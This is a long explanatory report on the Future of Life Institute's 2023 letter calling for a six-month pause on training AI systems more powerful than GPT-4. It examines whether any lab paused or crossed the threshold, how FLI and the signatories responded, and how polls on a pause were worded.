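# The AI pause letter six months on: what the press concluded in September 2023 and how the Future of Life Institute and the signatories replied

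## What the March 2023 letter asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. In September 2023, when the six months had run out, several news outlets reported that nobody had paused. How fair that verdict was depends on the wording of the request, which was narrower than the phrase "AI pause" suggests and vague about what counted as "more powerful" than GPT-4.

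### FLI, GPT-4 and training runs

FLI was founded in 2014 by a group that included Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, described it as among the most vocal organisations calling for AI regulation. Some people took the letter as an attempt to slow a competitor, because the Musk Foundation is a major donor to FLI and Musk had co-founded OpenAI before breaking with it in 2018. Tegmark denied this and said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

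According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Everyone else learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign. Some signed with reservations. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, wrote on Twitter that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. A signatory's later remarks are therefore weak evidence of what the letter asked for.

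OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. It is a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text of its own. It could write software and scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam for American lawyers, according to Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development*. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, called it the most powerful AI system ever released. That made it the leading frontier model, a term for the most capable models of a given time.

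A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data before release. Outsiders seldom see the run, and the model can come out long after it ends. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company had waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). On that schedule, a model released in July 2023 could have come from a run that ended in January, before FLI called for a pause. A run that began in April might remain unknown to the public until the following year.

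### The request, clause by clause

FLI addressed the letter to "all AI labs" and wanted the pause to "include all key actors", but didn't name any. In its FAQ, FLI said only a "very small pool of actors" could train the systems covered by the pause, so most labs could comply without changing anything.

The letter asked AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also said that developers should build powerful systems only once there was confidence that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, a condition that had no time limit. A lab that paused for six months and then resumed with nothing else changed would have completed the minimum pause without meeting that condition.

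The pause also had to be "public and verifiable". FLI wanted this because it believed the labs were in a race to the bottom, in which each company becomes less cautious because it expects its rivals to do the same. It thought the labs would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. A quiet delay at one company would have done little to relieve it, since rivals would not have known about the delay. The letter did not say who would verify the pause or what access they would have to the companies' computers, as Kahn observed on the day it came out.

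FLI wrote that if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". It did not specify which governments or how soon the labs had to act.

The time had a purpose. Labs and independent experts were to write a shared set of safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI, with outside experts auditing the result. Systems that followed the protocols were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard of proof familiar from criminal trials. Research was meanwhile to turn to making existing models more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. Developers were also to work with policymakers on a long list of institutions:

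- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing power
- watermarking and similar methods for telling synthetic material from real and for tracing leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

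No legislature does all this in half a year, and FLI conceded in its FAQ that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It presented the pause as a way to channel political will towards these measures. That most of them were unfinished in September 2023 is therefore poor evidence against the letter, whatever one thinks of the labs' conduct.

### The GPT-4 threshold

The letter's central demand depended on a comparison with GPT-4, but the letter gave no rule for making it. Margaret Mitchell, a former head of ethical AI research at Google whose work FLI had cited, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI addressed the question in its FAQ, writing that most researchers regard the total computation used in a training run as "a good proxy for how powerful it is" and that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold.

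Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. It grows with the size of the model and the amount of data the model learns from. It is a much more practical basis for a pause than ability, because a lab can calculate it in advance from the number of chips and how long it plans to use them, but can't test a model's abilities before the model exists. OpenAI had also said that it might at some point be important for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of compute used for new models. FLI quoted this statement in the letter and added, "That point is now."

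FLI did not put a number on the threshold, however. OpenAI had broken with custom by withholding details of GPT-4, as Akhil (2023) noted in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, so anyone outside the company who wanted to use compute as the proxy had to estimate it for both GPT-4 and the new model.

The letter and its FAQ also define the limit inconsistently. The limit is "more powerful than GPT-4" in the letter, but "larger than GPT-4" in one FAQ answer and based on training compute in another. A model could exceed GPT-4 on one of these measures but not on the others. If a lab used half of GPT-4's compute but better data, and its model beat GPT-4 on every exam, the lab would have broken the pause as measured by ability but not by compute. The reverse would be true of a model trained with twice the compute that gave mediocre results. Altman gave a reason to take such cases seriously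 in April, when he said that the era of ever-bigger models was ending and that "we'll make them better in other ways", as Meyer (2023) reported in Fortune. OpenAI was already extending GPT-4 with plugins, which let the model draw on outside data and take actions on a user's behalf, making the product more capable without requiring a larger model.

FLI said it was not seeking a ban on AI research in general or on the use of systems already on the market. The letter did not ask companies to stop releasing products, raising money, buying chips or training models no more powerful than GPT-4, which matters when judging the launches of summer 2023. An early criticism, *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* on spinellis.gr, argues that the threshold would freeze OpenAI at its current level while competitors, some with employees or executives among the signatories, improved their own models. The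 objection to the scheme's fairness has force, and it also shows how much AI development could continue even if every company observed the pause.

### Dates and signatures

Sources give different dates for the letter because FLI dated the text 22 March 2023 and released it to the public a week later. The press had it under embargo, but it leaked on social media before the embargo ended. TIME published Perrigo's article at 04:01 Universal Time on Wednesday 29 March, one minute past midnight in New York, and Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, posted the text on a discussion forum three minutes later. It was still Tuesday evening on the American west coast, which probably explains why Vice and some of the letter's critics, including Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), put publication on Tuesday 28 March. FLI counts from the date on the text, and its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires,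 Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) places the six-month mark on 22 September, although the public had seen the letter for a week less than that.

The signature counts vary far more, from the "hundreds" announced by Bengio's institute, Mila, in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, to 50,000. They differ partly because the list grew. Perrigo reported more than 1,000 names at release, and Kahn more than 1,100 a few hours later. Some accounts give a figure of over 500, which would fit an earlier stage. Growth alone cannot explain the gap on 31 March, when Reuters reported more than 1,800 signatures and Akhil, in FLI's own newsletter, reported over 30,000.

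The signature counts probably differ because of a backlog. Pranksters had added false names, including those of Bill Gates, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Altman, who was made to appear to be calling on his own company to stop. FLI removed the false names and froze the visible list at a little over 1,100 while it went on collecting signatures, according to a notice that Gorrell reproduced in Pirate Wires. Journalists who relied on the visible list would have reported a far smaller number than FLI, which could count everyone who had signed. The highest figure, more than 50,000, comes from an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us*. The counter on the letter's page stands at 31,810, so the podcast's figure probably includes signatures that did not pass FLI's checks.

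These totals don't measure how many signatories could pause AI training. When the letter came out, Perrigo found no OpenAI employees on the list and at least four from Google, three of them at its AI laboratory DeepMind.

### The first objections

Altman replied at an MIT event on 13 April. SiliconANGLE reported that he thought FLI had skipped "most technical nuance" about which work should pause and had left out the safety problems of what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. He added that an earlier draft of the letter had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, saying, "We are not and won't for some time."

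*‘It won’t solve the challenges’* (Pringle, 2023) reports that Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, doubted that "asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges". FLI had asked all labs to pause. Gates's stronger objection was that he did not understand who could stop, or whether every country would agree to. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote on Twitter that only governments could enforce a moratorium and that they should not, because they would be halting a technology they did not understand.

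Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, whose paper on the dangers of language models is the letter's first reference, accused FLI of directing attention to imagined future minds. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and follow from the acts of the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulation to ensure transparency and accountability and to prevent exploitative labour practices.

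Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, declined to sign the letter because he thought FLI understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it". He granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing (*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky 2023).

### Two tests

The letter's wording allows two tests of the six-month window: whether any lab stopped, and whether any lab trained a system more powerful than GPT-4.

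Whether a lab paused and whether it crossed the letter's threshold are separate questions, and they can have different answers for the same company. If Altman's statement in April was true and remained so until 22 September, OpenAI trained no GPT-5 in those six months, but it had not stopped anything at FLI's request because it had not started. The two questions also need different evidence. FLI had asked for a public pause, so a lab that paused as the letter asked would have announced it, and a reporter can look for the announcement. Judging whether a lab crossed the threshold requires details of training runs, which companies seldom disclose, and a measure of power, which FLI had not specified.

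## What the press reported six months later, and whether the record supports it

When the six-month window closed on 22 September 2023, several news outlets reported that no AI company had paused, and some added that the technology was moving faster than before. Nobody did pause in the way FLI had asked, but few of the events the outlets cited show this, because few involved training a system more powerful than GPT-4. The claim that the technology was moving faster has much weaker support.

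### The reports

In *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*, published by Euronews on 21 September, Hurst wrote that it was fair to say "the major players did not press the pause button". He said more companies had instead joined the race with their own language models, and named Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2.

Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* came out the next day. It reported that the letter's organisers had "lost that battle" but might be winning a longer fight to slow AI down. Its only evidence for the lost battle was the remark that work was "still charging ahead", and it gave no company or model as an example.

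Semafor published an interview with Tegmark on the same day, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). In the introduction, Albergotti wrote that companies and consumers had "only accelerated their adoption of the technology". He also told Tegmark that there obviously hadn't been a pause. He gave no figures to support either statement.

The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* (2023), which drew on a Guardian interview with Tegmark, reported that the letter had not led to "any serious plans for a pause". Google was about to release its next model, Gemini. OpenAI had just introduced the image generator DALL-E 3 and was planning visual upgrades for GPT-4.

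The strongest language came in October, when Gizmodo wrote in *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) that AI had done nothing except "abruptly accelerate forward" and that the supposed pause was "more like a firing gun". Gizmodo Australia (2023) published the full list of 17 developments, which starts with Amazon's investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic and includes a Coca-Cola flavour that the company said it had created with AI.

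The Future of Life Institute did not contest the press's conclusion. In its newsletter issue *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, it told subscribers that a pause "never materialized" and that the "arms race" between AI companies had, if anything, intensified.

### Whether any lab announced a pause

Neither FLI nor the outlets found a lab that had announced a pause, and two forecasting sites reached the same answer on narrower questions.

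In *Will OpenAI or DeepMind make a public announcement*, users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, bet on whether either lab would say before the end of June 2023 that it intended to delay some of its research for safety reasons. This was a much lower bar than the letter's, since a delay to any work that improves AI capabilities would have been enough. The question resolved No. Some traders thought OpenAI already qualified because it held finished models back for months of safety checks. Others replied that delaying a release is different from delaying research. The letter called for a pause in training, so OpenAI's long wait before releasing GPT-4 would not have counted.

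Metaculus collects forecasts but does not take bets. Its question *At the end of May 2023, will these individuals' signature be in* covered Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. None of the five had signed the letter by the end of May.

Forecasters also thought later restraint was unlikely. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) opened in May 2023, inside the six-month window, and covered whether the labs would jointly commit to constrain their systems' capabilities before 2026. The forecast was 10% at one point and 0.5% near the deadline. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) is closer to the letter's proposal because it concerned a halt, for safety reasons, to all training runs above a certain size. Forecasters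 put the chance of that happening before 2026 at 2.5%, and later at 0.1%.

Eight days after the window closed, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. The answer was No for all three. The letter's fallback was government action, but Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions*, on limits to large training runs by January 2025, also resolved No.

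### What the cited events involved

The only activity the letter asked labs to stop was training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and most of the events in the press reports were not training runs of that kind.

| Event | Cited by | What it was | Training above the GPT-4 threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | The Decoder | Model due for release | Probably |
| Llama 2 | Hurst | Model release | No |
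| Claude 2 | Hurst | Model release | Probably not |
| DALL-E 3 | The Decoder | Image generator | Very unlikely |
| Vision for GPT-4 | The Decoder, Gizmodo Australia | New feature | No |
| Adobe Firefly, Zoom AI Companion | Gizmodo Australia | Products | No sign of it |
| Meta's planned rival to GPT-4 | Gizmodo Australia | Reported plan | No sign of it by September |
| Amazon's stake in Anthropic | Gizmodo Australia | Investment | No |
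| Founding of xAI | Gizmodo Australia | New company | No sign of it by September |

Llama 2 is the easiest of the models to compare with GPT-4. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), published by the research group Epoch AI, covers the training compute of 81 models. As late as April 2024, the largest model that anyone could download was Falcon-180B, which used about a fifth of GPT-4's compute. Meta had made Llama 2 downloadable, so it must have used less compute than Falcon-180B.

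Claude 2 is harder to judge, because Anthropic did not disclose how much compute it used. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10 trillion trillion operations to train, and Claude 2 is not among them. Epoch could not rule out another 22 models, so Claude 2's absence does not prove that it used less. But its 2024 successor, Claude 3 Opus, is listed at 16 trillion trillion, below the estimate of 21 trillion trillion for GPT-4, so Claude 2 could have exceeded GPT-4 only by using more compute than its successor. Epoch found no image generator that it would put on the list, so DALL-E 3 is very unlikely to have breached the pause.

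The GPT-4 upgrades again show that "more powerful" is ambiguous. A chatbot that can look at a photograph of a bicycle and explain how to lower the seat, as OpenAI's demonstration showed, does more than one that only reads text. But GPT-4 could already take images as input, and FLI had exempted the use of systems already on the market. Neither image input nor speech, which OpenAI added by converting the user's voice to text and the answer back to sound, required a successor to GPT-4.

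Amazon's money is good evidence that neither company planned to stop, because it could pay for larger training runs later, but it was not itself a training run. Musk's announcement of xAI on 12 July, less than four months after the letter he had signed, was also evidence of plans rather than of training. In *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*, Pastis (2023) found little on the company's website beyond a list of people and a goal. Gizmodo Australia had reason to call Musk inconsistent, but the first xAI model on Epoch's list is Grok-2, from the following year.

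Several other items on Gizmodo Australia's list were reactions to AI, including Altman's testimony to Congress, the Hollywood writers' agreement with the studios, a lawsuit by authors and a meeting of technology executives in Washington. Gizmodo had told readers the list would also cover society's responses, but these items are not evidence that a lab ignored the letter.

### Gemini

At its developer conference in May 2023, during the proposed pause, Google (2023) said that Gemini, its "next-generation foundation model", was "still in training". If Gemini was more powerful than GPT-4, continuing to train it went against the letter even if the run had begun earlier, because FLI had asked labs to stop immediately.

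Epoch AI estimates that training Gemini Ultra, the largest version of Gemini, took 50 trillion trillion operations, 2.4 times its figure for GPT-4. It labels both estimates "low-precision".

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how to calculate total operations from hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice. For OpenAI's earlier model ImageGPT, 2,500 chip-days at 125 trillion operations a second and 30% of top speed come to about 8 billion trillion operations. OpenAI gave no such details for GPT-4, so Epoch had to infer the hardware and duration from secondhand reports.

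Epoch estimated Gemini Ultra's compute from hardware clues and benchmark scores. For the benchmark method, it fitted a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then used the curve to estimate the compute behind Gemini's scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is almost as large as the gap in compute between Gemini Ultra and GPT-4.

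Epoch's database gives its compute estimates one of three confidence grades, with 90% ranges that extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in each direction. Epoch lists GPT-4 as an example of the least certain grade. Taken literally, that means the 90% range for GPT-4's compute runs from 0.7 to 650 trillion trillion operations.

The probability that Gemini Ultra used more compute than GPT-4 is about 62% with a factor of 31 for both models, 67% with a factor of 10, and 82% with a factor of 3. This rough calculation assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

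Some evidence favours the higher end. The start-up Inflection AI reported that its model Inflection-2 took 10 trillion trillion operations, and said that the next version, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of GPT-4's compute. If the later model took at least as much compute as the earlier one, as Epoch assumes, then GPT-4 took at least 25 trillion trillion operations, which is close to Epoch's own figure. This evidence is useful only if Inflection had a good idea of how much compute OpenAI had used, but the agreement suggests that the factor of 31 is too pessimistic.

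Gemini Ultra also looks more capable. Google reported in December 2023 that the model set new records on 30 of 32 benchmarks. Epoch used benchmark scores to estimate the compute, so the benchmark results and the compute estimate are not fully independent evidence.

The date is also in doubt, because Google planned to offer Gemini in several sizes and did not say in May which of them it was training. Gemini is therefore a probable breach of the letter's request, and the only probable one among the events the outlets cited. Only The Decoder mentioned Gemini, and it cited the coming release, which the letter had not asked Google to stop.

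### OpenAI

Gizmodo Australia wrote in October that OpenAI had not heeded the plea to pause. But in April Gizmodo had reported Altman's statement that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. Tech Newsday's *No GPT-5 yet, Altman says* (2023) reported on 8 June that training had still not begun and that OpenAI had a lot of work to do first. If that was true, OpenAI went at least the first 11 weeks of the proposed pause without training the model widely expected to exceed GPT-4.

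Altman's statements don't settle what happened over the summer, and they concern only one model. The letter's pause would have covered any system more powerful than GPT-4. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced that November, took 22 trillion trillion operations to train, compared with 21 trillion trillion for GPT-4. The difference is far smaller than the error in either estimate, so even if OpenAI trained GPT-4 Turbo during the proposed pause, outsiders couldn't tell from these figures whether it was more powerful than GPT-4.

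A summer without a large training run would not mean that OpenAI had complied, either. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post on the debate over pausing AI, says most people expected the companies to need more than six months of preliminary work before training their next big model. A lab in that position could have followed the letter exactly without any delay. Forecasters seem to have read Altman's remark in April as news about OpenAI's schedule. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) reported that a forecast on Manifold dropped after he spoke, but inferred that traders did not expect "too long a break".

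### Whether development sped up

None of the outlets compared the pace of AI development before and after March 2023 on the same measure. Axios and Hurst did not need to, since work can be "charging ahead" at a constant speed. Gizmodo, however, claimed that development had sped up. Its list of 17 developments would show this only alongside a similar list for the previous six months, when OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4.

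Albergotti's claim concerned adoption, which can rise while research slows. Adoption was already very fast before March. Pastis noted in July that ChatGPT had been the fastest-adopted app in history until Meta's social network Threads overtook it that month. Adoption may have accelerated further after March, but we would need figures to show that. When Albergotti asked Tegmark whether the technology had progressed faster or slower than expected, he replied, "About as expected."

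Steady growth can also feel like acceleration. AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), an interview with Epoch's director, discusses his finding that the training compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, compute at least doubles every six months, so each half-year brings larger models even if the growth rate stays the same. Compute growth sped up in 2023 only if it exceeded that rate.

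Epoch's estimates of training compute do not suggest a speed-up at the frontier. Google announced Gemini Ultra about nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4. At a growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, compute would increase by a factor of 2.8 to 3.3 over nine months, but Epoch's estimates put Gemini Ultra at only 2.4 times GPT-4. The estimates are too uncertain to call this a slowdown.

The number of large models supports the press reports better. Rahman and colleagues counted 21 new models trained with more than 0.1 trillion trillion operations in 2022 and 42 in 2023, and described the pace of releases as accelerating. This fits Hurst's observation that more companies had joined the race. The count is weaker evidence about the most powerful systems, because the cut-off is about a two-hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. The 2023 count also includes almost three months before the letter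 and more than three after the six months ended.

The outlets reported individual investment deals but gave no totals. Amazon's commitment to Anthropic was large, but Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI before FLI wrote the letter. Rahman and colleagues link the growth in compute to exponential increases in research spending, a trend that also began before 2023.

AI capabilities began improving faster in 2024, by two measures, so the six months after the pause letter fall in the slower period. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years of data as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. The evaluation group METR tracks how long a task AI can complete, and growth in that measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch notes that the change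 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with the labs' growing use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.

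## How the Future of Life Institute and the signatories answered

FLI agreed with the press that nobody had paused. It blamed the companies, called for governments to have the power to make them stop, and said that the public debate had made the letter a success. Its spokesmen had described that debate as a goal as early as April, which is evidence against the suspicion that FLI lowered its aims after the pause failed to happen. However, FLI often overstated the letter's effect on opinion and policy.

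### The statement of 21 September

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) the day before the six months ran out. In it, Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, accused AI companies of "recklessly rushing to build more and more powerful systems". He said the companies admitted they might need to pause, but were unable or unwilling to say when or how.

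In *AI Answers Now* (2023), FLI also put seven questions to the companies. Some were closer to accusations, such as whether the companies' systems could destroy civilisation. In the third, more practical question, FLI asked what would make a company pause, how it would do so, and how the public could be sure that it would not move its threshold for pausing as it got close. A company could answer with a written policy that outsiders could check. FLI had not met this standard itself in March, when it left the GPT-4 threshold vague.

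The statement mainly proposed registering large concentrations of computing power, auditing powerful systems, and licensing developers to deploy their systems only if they proved them safe. These measures would not necessarily have stopped the training that the letter had asked labs to pause, because a lab could train a model for months and apply for a licence only when it wanted to release it.

Two other FLI documents from that month dealt with training more directly. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, wrote *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (Brakel, 2023) for the British government, which was about to host the summit at Bletchley Park. He also asked for licences for large training runs, and noted that no company had developed the shared safety protocols FLI wanted, so the labs had not done the work that the pause was meant to make time for, either. In an opinion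 article for The Hill, *Six months later, our call to slow AI development is more crucial*, Aguirre wrote that the US government should at least be able to trigger a pause. He wanted a federal registry of giant AI experiments, and chips with built-in safety and verification features.

### What FLI's spokesmen said

Tegmark, FLI's president, was the most satisfied of the three men who spoke for it. He told Albergotti that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He said his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many had hidden their worries for fear of looking like Luddites. He was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter" in starting that conversation.

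The Decoder reported that he still wanted a pause on more powerful models until they met agreed safety standards. But he now expected it to come from regulation rather than from labs volunteering. He compared AI to medicines, which a company cannot sell until it has convinced the regulator that they are safe. Under a similar requirement, AI companies that could not yet show their models were safe would have to wait.

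Aguirre told Axios that he was "pretty hopeful" about the British summit process, which he considered the best bet for slowing AI down. Axios called this a subtle reframing of the original goal. Aguirre said the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had secured from leading companies were "not nearly up to the task". He pointed to China, where chatbots needed official approval, as proof that governments can slow AI down. But China's requirement applies to the release of products, so it is little evidence of whether a government could stop a training run.

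Brakel told Hurst that FLI had not expected the letter to get so much attention. By Tegmark's account, FLI had not expected a pause either. Brakel, too, had hopes for the summit, which he saw as a chance for governments to act where companies refused to.

### The signatories' statements

FLI published statements from eight prominent signatories alongside its own. The eight are not an independent sample, since FLI selected them, Tallinn co-founded FLI, and Bengio and Russell had advised on the letter. None of the eight repeated the letter's request that labs pause.

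Five of them thought that governments or the public had begun to pay attention. Bengio saw "a groundswell of alarm" and said that lawmakers had been very open to dialogue. Russell had once imagined humanity sending an out-of-office reply to an email from aliens who were about to arrive, and he wrote that after the letter humanity had returned to the office and read the email. Danielle Allen, a political scientist at Harvard, was relieved that public leaders had stepped up their efforts. Rachel Bronson, who ran the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was heartened that governments were starting to listen. Tallinn said that people wanted regulation even more than he had realised.

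Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari mostly repeated the warning. Wozniak feared that the worst people would turn AI into a weapon, and wanted laws that hold humans responsible for what it does. Harari compared AI to an alien fleet heading for Earth, though he said this alien intelligence was coming from our own laboratories.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a frequent critic of language models, was the least impressed. He had seen plenty of talk and "photo opportunities, but not enough action". He complained that there were still no new laws and that the major companies had not committed to being open about their training data. Neither Congress nor the European Union had passed any new laws, but China had recently enacted interim rules on generative AI, as Brakel noted in his advice for the summit.

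### Musk

Musk, who was not among the eight, had given his own account on 16 June, halfway through the proposed pause, at a technology conference in France. *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him as saying, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause." He had signed to put on record that he thought there should be one.

Musk was planning an AI of his own by April, when a headline in DP Tribune's *EU seeks AI regulation* mentioned his plan to develop "TruthGPT". He announced his company xAI in July. Neither step broke the terms of the letter. Someone who believes his rivals will not stop has an obvious reason to compete with them, but FLI blamed this same reasoning for the race to the bottom, and Musk was following it within weeks of signing. His signature is therefore poor evidence that he was willing to hold back.

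### Whether FLI had expected a pause

Tegmark's remark in September is convenient, because it is hard to say a campaign failed if it never expected to get what it asked for. The letter's wording only partly supports him. FLI called on the labs to pause "immediately" and pointed out that society had paused other dangerous technologies before. But it also proposed a government moratorium as a fallback, so it had at least considered that the labs might not pause.

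Two days after the letter's release, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained its hopes in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). Its "central hope" was that the companies would pause and work out together how to proceed more safely. FLI added that the call could also help build political will, and noted that UNESCO had already used the letter to urge its member states to act faster on its AI ethics principles.

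By 18 April, Tegmark was emphasising the debate. In a Reuters report carried by China Daily (2023), he said that a key goal had been "to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". The deadline was still five months away, but the letter had been out for almost three weeks and no lab had agreed to pause. Some outsiders had understood the letter this way from the start. Pichai, whose company was among those FLI wanted to pause, said in March that the letter was probably meant as a conversation starter, Mollman reported. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that a six-month pause was important almost entirely as a symbol and a precedent.

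The best evidence on the signatories comes from *Why They're Worried*, a study by two MIT students (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). They emailed the first hundred signatories who had public addresses and nearly all the early signatories with links to MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions. Of these, 21 were interviews, most of them in late April and early May, and the rest were questionnaire responses.

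Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. The technology executive Alessandro Perilli did not believe that any signatory expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and an anonymous signatory had not read all of it. They signed because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted somebody to take notice. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, thought the letter would give cautious companies some cover. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was counting on regulators and said that a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Joe Kwon, who researches the reliability of AI models, would be happy with more public attention even if the moratorium failed.

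Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for a university course and acknowledged that the sample was small and biased. About three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute, and MIT is overrepresented. The interviews took place when it was already fairly clear that the labs would not pause, so some signatories may have remembered being less hopeful in March than they actually were. But the study came out in June, so these signatories' explanation was not a response to the September headlines.

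Other signatories later gave similar accounts. In Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, the mathematician Olle Häggström said that a six-month pause had not been realistic and that the signatories had proposed it "for concreteness, to get the discussion going".

Tegmark's account of his goal therefore holds up, but what he expected is harder to check. FLI did not tell the public in March that it thought a pause unlikely. People who took the request literally had good reason to judge the letter by whether anyone paused.

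### Did the letter change public opinion?

Tegmark told Albergotti that opinion polls had "really changed after the letter". To show this, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after March 2023, and FLI cited no such comparison. Two of the figures in its September fact sheet come from a Monmouth University poll whose file is dated 15 February 2023, five weeks before the date on the letter. In that poll, 55% of Americans already thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, and 55% favoured a federal agency to regulate it.

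Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary survey results*, planned a better comparison of how the same Americans answered a question about managing AI in 2018 and five years later. But even a large change could have been caused by ChatGPT rather than by FLI.

FLI cited a YouGov (2023) poll of 20,810 American adults, conducted on 3 April, in which 69% supported a six-month pause and 4% strongly opposed it. Total opposition was 13%, but FLI left out the 9% who were somewhat opposed. YouGov also introduced the question by saying that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and gave no argument against a pause.

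Support was lower when pollsters worded the question differently. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) collected several polls on a pause. One, reported in *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), was by the think tank Rethink Priorities, which surveyed 2,444 adults and showed them arguments on both sides. Another was by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that favours caution.

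| Pollster | What the question concerned | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Six-month pause, after a description of the letter | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, later poll | Six-month pause, without that description | 58% | 23% |
| Rethink Priorities | Pause on AI research, after arguments for and against | 51% | 25% |
| AIPI with YouGov | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

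Supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one even in the least favourable of these polls. FLI was right that a pause was popular, but the 69% figure overstated the level of support.

Many of FLI's other figures also came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which commissioned YouGov to survey 1,001 voters online from 18 to 21 July. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reported that 72% wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. By contrast, when the firm Public First let people choose to continue at about the same pace, 39% chose that, 33% wanted to slow down and 11% wanted to accelerate, according to AI Impacts.

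Aguirre also cited the July poll when he said that a "bipartisan majority" wanted a federal agency for AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 56% of voters overall were in favour and 14% against. For Republicans, AIPI gives only a ratio of two to one in favour, which might not be a majority if many were undecided.

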